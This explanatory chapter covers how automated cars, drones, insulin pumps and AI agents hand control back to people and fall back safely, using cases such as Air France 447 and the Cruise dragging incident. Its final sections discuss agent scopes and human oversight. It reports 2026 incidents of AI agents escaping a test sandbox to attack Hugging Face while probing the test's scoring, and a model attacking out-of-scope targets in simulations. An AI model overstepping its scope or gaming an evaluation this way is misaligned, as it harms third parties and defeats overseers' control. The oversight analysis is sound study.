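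Anyone who relies on these figures should check the current amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes an amendment, since adopted, on terminology and lane changes. *UN R157* (2026) describes a further proposal that would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving.

### Handing over in confirmed steps

A request and a response are not enough if the two sides can disagree about who is in control. Pilots who share a cockpit avoid this with a spoken exchange, in which one offers the controls, the other accepts them and the first confirms. A specification can require the same of a machine:

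1. The system issues the request, with the reason and the time left.
2. The operator shows readiness through an action the system can sense.
3. The system checks that the operator's controls won't command anything unexpected.
4. The system releases control and announces that it has done so.

The system keeps control until the last step. It must never release control without confirmation, which is written □(release → confirmed) in the notation used earlier for the response pattern.

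The check on the controls is easy to forget. In April 2006, a Predator B drone that US Customs and Border Protection was flying along the Mexican border crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had frozen, so he switched control to the neighbouring console, which had been operating the camera. A lever on each console adjusted the iris when the console was operating the camera, but controlled the engine's fuel supply when it was flying the aircraft. The lever on the second console was in the position that cuts off the fuel, so the engine stopped when that console took over. The pilot could see that the drone was losing height but not why. It hit the ground near a house, without injuring anybody.

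The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist as part of the probable cause. The checklist would have had him match the levers before switching. Safe transfer depended on the assumption that he would use it, although the console's software could have compared the lever positions itself. "A console shall not accept control while any of its levers would change the aircraft's current state" is a requirement that a tester can check on the ground in an afternoon. This transfer was between two consoles rather than from an autonomous system to a person, but a driver who takes over with a foot resting on the accelerator poses the same problem.

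UN Regulation 157 covers most of this exchange between car and driver. During a request to take over, the driver's grip on the wheel switches off the system only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance from a gaze at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The car blanks any film or game on its own displays as soon as it issues the request, and it must be able to operate the wipers, lights and demister so that the driver doesn't take over behind a fogged windscreen. After the system switches off, the car may not switch automatically to a lesser form of continuous assistance, which a driver could mistake for automated driving.

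### An autopilot that let go at once

Air France flight 447 shows what can happen without such an exchange. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received contradictory speeds, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. The crew never recovered it, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

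The French investigators, the BEA, found that valid speed readings had returned within about a minute. They pointed to the crew's surprise, their lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, and the absence of a clear display showing that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds.

The autopilot handed back control with no notice, although the danger was not immediate. The aircraft was level, and the recommended response to unreliable airspeed is essentially to hold a known pitch and thrust. Perhaps the autopilot should have done this for half a minute while alerting the crew to what had failed. The objection that software should not fly an aircraft on data it has just rejected is weaker here, because holding pitch and thrust doesn't require a valid airspeed. It is impossible to know whether the delay would have saved the flight. The crew had minutes to recover and didn't understand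 the situation, so the missing explanation may have mattered as much as the missing notice.

### Asking too often

Handing back control at the slightest doubt can create extra work for the user, though an author may want to do so after cases like these. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, one of the first insulin pumps to adjust background insulin automatically, leaves its automatic mode under several conditions, including prolonged high glucose and missing sensor data. The wearer then has to deal with the cause before the automatic mode can resume.

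Berget and colleagues (2020) followed 92 children and young adults who started using the system. They spent about 66% of the time in automatic mode in the first month and about 51% by the sixth. About 30% had given it up altogether. Lal and colleagues (2019) found that about a third of users had stopped within a year, most often because of problems with the sensor. Young people who had stopped complained to Messer and colleagues (2020) about calibrations, alarms and the time it took to keep the system working.

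These studies had no comparison group, and they can't separate the burden of the exits from the burden of a sensor that needs a lot of attention. The exits also had a purpose, because glucose that stays high for hours can mean that insulin is no longer reaching the body, and the pump can't fix a blocked tube. But a person who switches off the automatic mode for good loses its protection at all times, including the nights when it would have worked well. A safety case that counts only the harm each handback prevents will miss that loss.

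Frequent false requests also slow the response to real ones. Bliss and colleagues (1995) found that most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Even a very accurate trigger can produce many false requests if the system checks it continuously. If the motorway feature checks for a fault ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false result, the driver gets a false request about every 2.8 hours.

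Requiring three bad results in a row would delay the request by 0.2 seconds, or 7 m at 130 km/h. This would nearly eliminate false requests if the errors were independent, but they rarely are, because low sun or spray can mislead a camera for several seconds. The company therefore has to measure the improvement on real roads. The specification can then set a limit, such as "no more than one unplanned request per ten hours of automated driving". Regulation 157 already requires cars to record each request and its cause, so the manufacturer has the data to check whether the limit is met.

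If the feature exceeds the ceiling, the author should loosen or remove a trigger only when there is another way to control the hazard it addresses, such as driving more slowly or using a sensor that works in low sun.

### Repairing a published requirement

Published requirements offer limited help with choosing the handback point or the time it needs. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories and 21 subcategories, then tests the scheme on another 448 requirements from 19 sources. The second set had only one requirement on recovering from failure, three on starting or restarting the system and four on overriding it or shutting it down. None required a decision aid to tell its user when it could not handle a problem.

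Mavridou and colleagues see a gap in how such teams behave at failure, restart and handover. They chose their sources to cover varied fields, not as a representative sample, and their counts depend partly on how they drew their categories. Another 16 requirements deal with who is responsible for what, and 15 with safe modes and staying safe when a transfer fails. Even a generous count that includes these leaves handover with a small share of the total.

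One of their examples, from a NASA standard, requires a robot to take protective action or ask the operator to take control safely "if the system's operational safety threshold is exceeded". Nobody could fail a test of this sentence, because it doesn't say which quantity has a threshold or how soon the robot must act. For the motorway feature, its vague terms could become the following:

| Vague term | Replacement |
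|---|---|
| Operational safety threshold | The distance to the nearest known point ahead where the feature's conditions end |
| Is exceeded | Before that distance falls below 10v + v²/8 metres, with v in metres per second |
| Protective action or a request | A request first; braking at up to 4 m/s² if the driver hasn't taken over after 10 seconds |
| Safely take control | The camera confirms eyes on the road and the wheel senses a grip before the feature lets go |

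The "or" needs the most thought because it lets the robot choose between acting and asking, and the right choice depends on how long an answer takes to arrive. A rover on Mars would have to act on its own, since a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth. The car can ask first because it has kept enough road ahead to stop afterwards.

The requirement can be written as: "While engaged, the feature shall request a takeover before the distance to the nearest known limit falls below 10v + v²/8 metres. It shall keep control until it has confirmed the driver's gaze and grip. If it has not confirmed both within 10 seconds, it shall brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop before the limit." At 110 km/h, the request must start at least 422 m before the limit. Limits that appear without notice need a separate requirement: "The feature shall request a takeover within 1 second of detecting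 a previously unknown limit, and shall always be able to stop within its current detection distance."

A tester can now put a limit on the map of a closed track, approach it at 110 km/h and ignore the car's request to take over. The car fails if it issues the request less than 422 m before the limit or stops beyond the limit. On the next run, the driver grips the wheel while looking at a phone, and the car fails if it hands over control.

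## Stating what happens when nobody takes over

The handback requirement for the motorway feature makes the car brake after 10 seconds without a takeover and stop before the limit. It doesn't specify where on the road the car stops or what happens next if the driver is asleep. Drivers may also refuse to take over, perhaps by pressing "not now" to finish a film, or they may grip the wheel and look up, then let go to catch a sliding laptop. If the specification gives no result for these cases, the programmer has to pick one. The simplest code releases control when the timer runs out, which leaves a car travelling at 110 km/h without a driver.

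### From the request to recovery

The table lists the stages for the motorway feature. The 4 seconds, the 10 seconds and the braking rate come from UN Regulation 157, and the other details are invented.

| Stage | Begins | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | At the handback point | Gives the reason and the time left, and keeps driving |
| Escalation | After 4 seconds without a response | Adds a louder sound and shakes the seat |
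| End of waiting | After 10 seconds | Switches on the hazard lights |
| Fallback manoeuvre | Immediately afterwards | Brakes at up to 4 m/s² and steers to a stopping place |
| Minimal risk condition | At standstill | Applies the parking brake and calls a control room |
| Recovery | When somebody has dealt with the cause | Lets the driver leave, or waits for a tow truck |

A driver's refusal to take over should not stop the countdown. Saying "not now" can silence an early announcement while the motorway exit is still five minutes away, but it has no effect after the formal request. When a decision is reserved for the operator, refusal and silence need different results. If the inspection drone's operator refuses to let it close the gas valve, the operator has decided, and the drone moves on. If nobody answers, the drone leaves the valve alone and repeats the request until its battery rule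 sends it home.

A half-completed takeover is harder to specify. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road safety group ETSC proposed rules for it in September 2026, in a series of amendments to the new UN regulations that GlobalAutoRegs lists. As the user took over, the system would gradually reduce its steering and braking, and it could increase them again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. If the user was not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the system would cancel the handback, start the fallback and promptly tell the user why. If the user had asked for control without being prompted by the system, it could go back to driving instead.

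Another of these amendments would have the system skip the takeover request and go straight to the fallback if too little time remains for a safe transition. These amendments came only three months after the regulations' approval, so even experts who have worked on a text for years can leave parts of this sequence unclear.

The fallback manoeuvre may also need a part that has just failed. In the motorway feature's table of faults, a dirty camera leads to a takeover request and then a halt, because the radar cannot detect lane markings. The car needs 422 m to stop from 110 km/h, including the distance it travels while waiting for a takeover, and it would have to keep to its lane all that way without detecting the markings. If it braked at once, it would stop in 117 m. The specification must therefore either drop the wait for this fault or require a second camera that can follow a lane for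 422 m.

The specification needs to state when the car may resume driving after a stop, or it may set off again into the same fog. The European Commission allows a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. A self-check can confirm that a camera is clean again, but not that a driver who fainted is fit to drive.

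### In the lane, on the shoulder or in a refuge

A car can reach the least risky condition available to it and still be in unacceptable danger. Brettin and colleagues adopt a distinction by Stolte and colleagues between a minimal risk condition and a safe state. The term "minimal risk condition" sounds like a guarantee of safety, while the UN's newer term, "mitigated risk condition", implies less.

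The danger depends on the stopping manoeuvre and on how long the car then stands where it stopped. If r is the risk of a serious crash on the way to the stopping place, λ the risk per hour of standing there and T the hours until the car moves, the total risk is roughly r + λT. The figures below are invented and give serious crashes per 100,000 stops.

| Stopping place | Getting there (r) | Each hour standing (λ) | Total if the car leaves after 1 minute | Total if it leaves after 30 minutes |
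|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 1 | 200 | 4 | 101 |
| Shoulder | 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Refuge 1.5 km ahead | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Stopping in the lane is slightly less dangerous than the alternatives if the car stands there for one minute, but by far the most dangerous option if it stands there for half an hour. The ranking also depends on the traffic and the car's condition. Standing in the lane is much less dangerous in a traffic jam moving at walking pace, and crossing two lanes to reach the shoulder is riskier for a car with a broken side sensor.

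Even a stop in the lane carries a risk while the car is braking. Suppose a car at 80 km/h brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs a gap of about 44 m to avoid a collision but has only 22 m. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the follower stops in time, but a follower who takes 2.5 seconds to react still hits it. Brettin and other colleagues varied the braking and the follower's reaction time in an earlier simulation study of cars that lose contact with a remote driver. They judged straight-line braking on an urban road potentially unsafe, with a high probability of a rear-end collision even at decelerations typical of human drivers. The British guide BSI Flex 1886 calls stopping in a straight line "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

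### A drone without a link, a pump without a sensor

A drone can't park on a shoulder when it loses its radio link. It can hover, return or land, and each of these can be the wrong choice. Hovering gives the link time to come back but uses up the battery. Suppose the inspection drone loses its link 4 km from base with 16 minutes of flight time left. At an airspeed of 10 m/s against a 4 m/s headwind, it needs about 11 minutes to get home, and its abort rule keeps three minutes in reserve, so it can hover for just under two minutes. Returning in a straight line could take it into the crane it flew around on the way out, so it should retrace its route. Landing at once is sensible if the drone is over a meadow, but it would be dangerous over a road.

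JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, publishes a method for assessing such flights called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). Under SORA, the operator or the drone responds to an abnormal situation with a contingency procedure, such as returning home or landing at a site chosen in advance. The operator has to reserve airspace around the planned flight for this procedure. If the procedure fails and control of the operation is lost, an emergency procedure follows, which may mean cutting the engines. The operator also has to plan a buffer on the ground for a drone that comes down outside the reserved airspace. By SORA's simplest rule, the buffer is at least as wide as the drone's height above the ground, so a drone at 60 m needs a buffer of at least 60 m.

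In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost the link to its operators during a test flight in Maryland. It was supposed to return to base by itself, but a software fault prevented that, and it flew about 23 miles towards Washington and into restricted airspace before operators regained control. A lost-link procedure needs its own tests, including one with the link switched off.

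The same question arises for medical devices that measure a patient and adjust the treatment automatically. In IEC 60601-1-10, the standard that covers these devices, "fallback mode" is the term for what a device does when it can no longer adjust treatment based on its measurements. In guidance issued in 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to explain how a device enters and leaves its fallback modes and how it informs the user.

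The MiniMed 670G insulin pump has a two-step fallback. If it has no usable glucose readings, it delivers insulin at a fixed rate for up to 90 minutes. If the readings are still missing after that, it returns to the background rate programmed for the wearer. It can do this while the wearer is asleep, when nobody is likely to answer an alarm.

"Revert to a fixed setting" is still ambiguous, because it could mean the last setting or one chosen in advance. If a faulty sensor has just reported very high glucose, the pump may have raised the dose, and keeping it there could be fatal. A rate chosen in advance avoids this. Stopping altogether would also be wrong, because people with type 1 diabetes need some insulin all the time. Stopping a drug that holds up a patient's blood pressure can be dangerous within minutes, but stopping a sedative that slows breathing may be the best choice.

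### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

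Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and they reported in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after such collisions to clear the road. One camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

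Pulling over was a reasonable design. Fire crews in San Francisco had complained for months about driverless cars getting in their way, and a car with a scraped door should not block a junction. But pulling over is a movement, and the specification for any movement has to include the conditions under which the car must not make it. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one.

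The missing requirement could read: "After contact with a person or an unidentified object, the vehicle shall stop and remain stationary until a remote operator or a rescuer has confirmed that nobody is beneath or touching it." In the notation used earlier, this becomes □((contact ∧ stopped) → (stationary W clear)), where A W B means A holds unless and until B does. The trigger has to include contact with anything the car can't identify. A rule that applied only to detected pedestrians would have failed in San Francisco, because the software had lost track of the pedestrian.

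The European Commission's 2022 text would not clearly have prevented this. After an accident, it requires the vehicle to aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It forbids the vehicle to resume normal operation until self-checks or an operator have confirmed that it is in a safe state. A manufacturer could argue that pulling over is part of the manoeuvre and so needs no confirmation. Staying stopped would also satisfy the text, so whoever writes the specification decides which of the two the vehicle does.

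Banning all movement after a collision would create another hazard if the car had stopped on a railway crossing. In July 2026, the UN drafters discussed guidance on what a feature without a fallback user should do after a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one proposal makes an exception for a vehicle that has to move before anybody can verify the state of its driving system. It also allows a police officer or other road safety agent, who can look under the car for what its sensors miss, to drive it manually.

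The other fallbacks need conditions like these too:

| Fallback | Forbidden when | Use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Car pulls over | It has touched a person or something unidentified | Stay where it is and call for help |
| Car moves to the shoulder | It can't see the lanes it must cross | Stop in its lane with hazard lights on |
| Drone flies home | The route is blocked, or the battery won't last | Land at the nearest site chosen in advance |
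| Drone lands where it is | People or a road are below | Fly to a chosen site |
| Pump keeps a fixed rate | The last reliable reading was low and falling | Suspend insulin for a limited time and sound the alarm |

Each prohibition removes a fallback, and together they may remove every one. For example, a drone that is forbidden to land on a crowd may be above one with too little battery to fly clear. The author has to check that at least one fallback remains in every situation the system can get into. If none does, the system must either turn back earlier or stay out of that situation, which the drone can do by taking a route that avoids crowds.

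### Remote driving and the ability to stop

A car that calls a remote driver at roadworks also needs a fallback that still works if the connection drops. Companies choose where to offer remote driving mainly by the quality of the mobile network, but Brettin and colleagues propose starting from what the vehicle can do without a connection. Let R be the conditions in which a remote driver can drive the vehicle over a working connection, and M those in which the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself. Remote driving is then acceptable only in R ∩ M. A separate system built only for stopping can make M larger than the domain in which the car drives itself, because it doesn't have to find a way through the roadworks.

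In the worked example, a manufacturer wants to use a motorway with a speed limit of 80 km/h:

| Weather | Automated system can drive | Vehicle can stop safely without a connection | Remote driving acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Snow | No | No | No |

An authority could permit the service in summer, when snow is very unlikely, and refuse it in winter. Because the car stops by itself if the connection drops in the rain, the connection doesn't have to meet the car industry's integrity levels for safety-critical parts, and the company can manage its quality like that of an ordinary component.

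Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that the method has drawbacks. A vehicle that can always stop safely without a person is in effect a Level 4 system, although companies often present remote driving as a way to avoid building one. The stopping system may fail in the same conditions as the driving system, so remote driving can't extend a vehicle's domain without limit. The vehicle must also detect that it is about to leave M. If rain turns to snow and the monitor misses the change, the car keeps driving without a dependable fallback.

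Brettin and colleagues neither design nor test the stopping system. One of them works for Vay, which runs remotely driven cars and would benefit from not having to guarantee its connections. That doesn't undermine their logic, but it is an open question whether anybody can build the stopping system at a reasonable price. Their architecture also differs from the one in ISO 23793-1, the international standard for these manoeuvres, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system rather than of a dedicated system.

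### The UN dispute over where to stop

The UN's new driving rules require a vehicle to reach a mitigated risk condition in certain situations but do not specify how it gets there or where it ends up. According to guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space. Based on the table of invented risks above, some of these options could be ten times as dangerous as others.

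Drafters disagreed about whether features with and without a fallback user should meet the same standard. An earlier draft of the guidance implied that one kind could meet a lower standard than the other. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) tried to correct this in April. SAE argued that any feature that leaves its operating conditions must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user. It added that a feature without a fallback user doesn't rely on one for its fallback, even if somebody is sitting in the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs lists a recommendation, made four days later, to leave the explanation out until the next phase of work.

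The case for different standards depends on T, the time the car stands still, and the reason for the stop is a better guide to T than the type of feature. If the fallback user drives away after a minute, stopping in the lane may be no worse than stopping on the shoulder. After a sudden fault that left no time for a request, the user may well be awake and ready to do that. But the car usually makes this kind of stop because the user has not responded, and somebody who has slept through a siren and a shaking seat probably won't drive away a minute later. SAE has the better argument for that case. Another set of requirements summarised by GlobalAutoRegs does distinguish by type. It lists a safe area among the stopping places for Level 4 systems, while a feature whose fallback user may still intervene only has to aim for the roadside or, after a severe failure, its own lane.

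"Safe location" also needs a definition, because without one nobody can judge whether a vehicle has failed to reach it. In another April paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place and doesn't require manufacturers to report a stop in one. In July, the drafters removed the passage on the chosen stopping place from the reporting guidance. They agreed to return later to cases in which the place may have contributed to a collision with the stopped vehicle. In September, Britain listed the definition of a mitigated risk condition among the open questions, and Canada proposed that the system be required to select such a condition as well as attempt to reach it. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

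A manufacturer that wants to sell a car before then has to write its own definition. For the motorway feature, it could write: "The fallback shall end in a refuge if the car can safely reach one before its limit. Otherwise it shall end on the shoulder, with the whole car outside the running lanes. It shall end in a running lane only if a fault, an obstacle or a prohibition rules out both." A tester can park a van on the shoulder, disable a side sensor and leave the takeover request unanswered, then check where the car stops. In another run, a dummy lies against the front wheel after an impact, and the car fails if it moves at all.

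## Writing the specification for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks through software tools. It might book travel, sort a mailbox or change a company's code. Its specification has the same four parts as a car's. Physics determined the car's numbers, but there is no equivalent of stopping distance for working out when an agent has to ask for help. A wrong command can also take effect before anybody has read it. However, an agent can often wait. It can hold a drafted email until morning, whereas the car needs 422 m to hand over safely from 110 km/h.

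| Part | Motorway feature | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep the lane and a safe distance | An authorised scope: which goals it may pursue, which systems it may change, what it may spend |
| Operating conditions | Road, weather, sensors | Tools, data, permissions and working monitoring |
| Operator | A driver who takes over on request | An approver, who decides before certain actions, or a supervisor, who watches and can step in |
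| Handback point | A distance before the limit | A rule for stopping to ask |

The conditions should also identify the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, H is the harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and permissions), E is the environment the agent acts on, and U is the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Coding agents built on the same model can perform very differently when engineers redesign the commands available to them. A specification that names only the model therefore leaves out part of the tested system, and a company that changes the harness can't assume that its old test results still hold.

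### The scope in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, requires an agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as spending money or gaining access to data) and when it must pause for clarification or approval. Neither a developer nor a user can override this requirement. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date the requirement to September 2025 and list a further revision of the *Model Spec* in August 2026, so citations should give the version.

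In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to book flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes to look for non-stop flights, reserve three nights, spend no more than $4,000 and finish within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling their side effects. Here the two most consequential missing details are the budget and the deadline, so the agent suggests both and asks the user whether they are right.

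OpenAI also wants scopes in a form that software can check, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. This is a real improvement on prose. A payment service can refuse a charge above the maximum without interpreting anything. The remaining rules are strict:

- The agent may not leave the scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. It has to ask for a wider one.
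- Hacking, deception, acquiring resources, starting other agents and modifying itself are forbidden unless its instructions explicitly authorise them.
- Any agent to which it delegates work has the same scope and must obey the same orders to stop.
- Every scope has a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until somebody confirms a new scope.

The timer is a fallback for an absent operator, but the provision sets no length for it, and stopping is not always safe. If the timer runs out after the agent has paid for a non-refundable flight but before it has found a hotel, the traveller is left with a flight and no hotel. Elsewhere OpenAI tells the agent to prepare for an abrupt stop, for instance by making a backup or a trial run before a step it can't reverse, and to prefer reversible steps, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. For the trip, the specification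 could include this requirement: "The agent shall hold both the flight and the hotel before it pays for either."

The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it. "The agent stays within its scope" is therefore an assumption, like "the driver stays awake" for the motorway feature. It becomes a requirement only where something outside the model checks it, as the payment service does.

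### What users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by McCain and colleagues, gives figures on how people supervised agents in late 2025 and early 2026. One sample contains 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's Claude models. The others come from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and include 500,000 each of sessions, completed turns and user interruptions. A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts work until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it.

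Half of all turns were over within about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then shortened somewhat. The way people supervised the agent changed with experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

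Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Newcomers approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company also mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and newcomers may approve each action only because they haven't yet changed the default setting, which requires it.

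Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The reasons are useful to anyone who has to write a stopping rule:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
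| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval, so a rule that covers only dangerous actions would miss most of the situations in which this agent needed a person. Missing credentials should have their own entry in a specification, because an agent that lacks access can either ask for it or look for another way in, and the author should not leave that choice to the agent.

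Anthropic acknowledges that the study can't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. Claude itself classified the data, and nearly all the Claude Code data concerns programming, where a failed test often exposes a mistake. In law or medicine, a user might have to redo the work to find the mistake.

Among the customers' agents, 80% of tool calls appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The second figure is probably too high, since Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about eight approvals if a person approved only the irreversible ones, few enough to consider each properly. Anthropic argues against regulations that require approval of every action. It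 sells the agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but these figures support its argument.

### Writing the triggers in advance

If people can't review every action an agent takes, they have to decide in advance when it must involve them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that the person the agent acts for should write a "normative agenda" before it starts. The agenda contains rules, constraints and values, along with escalation conditions that determine when the agent must involve a person. After each engagement, that person inspects the logs and revises the agenda.

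Baum and colleagues use the running example of an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It processes dozens of messages an hour, so checking each reply would defeat the purpose of having it. Reading a monthly summary would be too late to stop it from sending a journalist an unpublished result. An escalation condition such as "ask before discussing unpublished work with anybody outside the group" avoids both problems. It also states a rule that a human secretary would pick up from colleagues. An agent has no such professional socialisation, they point out, so the specification has to include the reasons behind the work.

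There are two ways to make an agent stop, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls checkpoints and escalation. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step, however well the work is going. The agent escalates when it judges that it should not continue alone, perhaps because its inputs contradict each other. An auditor can verify a checkpoint by reading the workflow, but escalation depends on how well the agent judges its own limits. A checkpoint is therefore safer when the specification's writer knows in advance that a step is dangerous.

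Safin and Balta also distinguish who authorises an action from whether anybody can undo it. For example, a manager can approve a payment that can't be refunded. An agent that only prepares a draft for a caseworker to submit needs less supervision than one that files the document itself, even if both do the same reasoning.

Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 similarly recommended that people make structured decisions at defined intervention points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. They would relax approval requirements only once an agent has shown it is reliable. Singapore's governance framework for agents lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and limits set by the user as occasions for human approval. The meeting's participants also insisted that the means of stopping an agent be outside its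 control, and that whoever runs the environment be able to reverse the agent's effects, since halting an agent does not undo what it has already done.

Most of these proposals are based on uncertainty, novelty, stakes or drift (a gradual change in what the agent does). None of these can be tested without a more specific definition. The table gives possible definitions for the correspondence agent, with invented figures.

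| Trigger | Too vague | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Ask when unsure | Ask if the calendar and the email give different dates for the same meeting |
| Novelty | Ask about unusual requests | Ask before the first reply to an address that is not in the past two years' mail |
| Stakes | Ask before anything important | Ask before sending a file marked "unpublished" or agreeing to spend over €200 |
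| Drift | Ask if behaviour changes | Stop after declining 15 invitations in a day, when the usual number is five |

Like the car's low-confidence trigger, the uncertainty entry relies on a disagreement between two sources, not on the model's own confidence score. Drift is the hardest to detect because each refusal may look reasonable by itself, so something other than the agent should count the refusals.

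### Agents that outpace their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people can do what these rules require. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. While pursuing their own goal, the user must also grant permissions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its consequences. After enough prompts, people stop looking closely at what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. OpenAI similarly warns that a scope with too many trivial confirmations could teach users to confirm everything.

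Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's warning about lost practice to people who supervise agents. In research the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct. The paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from self-reports and older forms of automation.

Anthropic's figures only partly resolve the objection. If users interrupt more often as they gain experience, they have evidently not stopped paying attention altogether. But 17% of the interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive, which a user can notice without understanding the work. Settling the matter would require a count of the errors that both the agent and the user missed, which the study does not have.

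Triggers written in advance reduce the number of questions, but a tired person can still click "yes" to the few that remain. The specification should therefore treat attention as limited. It can cap questions per shift and require each one to state the proposed action, the reason for asking, how to undo the action and what will happen if nobody answers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction at important moments and rotating supervisors. A simple way to add friction is to have the approver type the name of the system about to change. The company can also occasionally insert a harmless request that should be refused and check who approves it.

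If the questions exceed the cap, the agent needs a narrower scope or better tools. Raising the cap would only produce faster approvals.

### Three incidents in 2026

A limit can fail because nobody stated it, because somebody stated it but nothing enforced it, or because the agent disregarded it. A better-written specification prevents only the first kind of failure. Three events in 2026 show how much this matters, although public accounts leave some details unclear.

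In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

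OpenAI had set the isolation as a limit, but its test environment did not enforce it. The October 2025 Model Spec already prohibited unauthorised hacking and told models to act as if their side effects were real, even when they were probably in a test. The wording of the limit may also have had a gap. A hacking test has to authorise some hacking, so its instructions have to list the permitted targets. If these instructions did not, that part of the limit was unstated. Even a perfect list, however, would not have closed a route out of the test environment.

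The second case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested Astra with its protective filters off, so its figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use.

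If the testers told the model its scope, it disregarded a stated limit. If "out of scope" was only their own understanding of the task, a clearer instruction might have lowered the rate. If both models received the same instructions, the difference between them suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation. Whoever writes a specification can't tell from the text alone how often an agent will obey it, and that rate may change with the next model.

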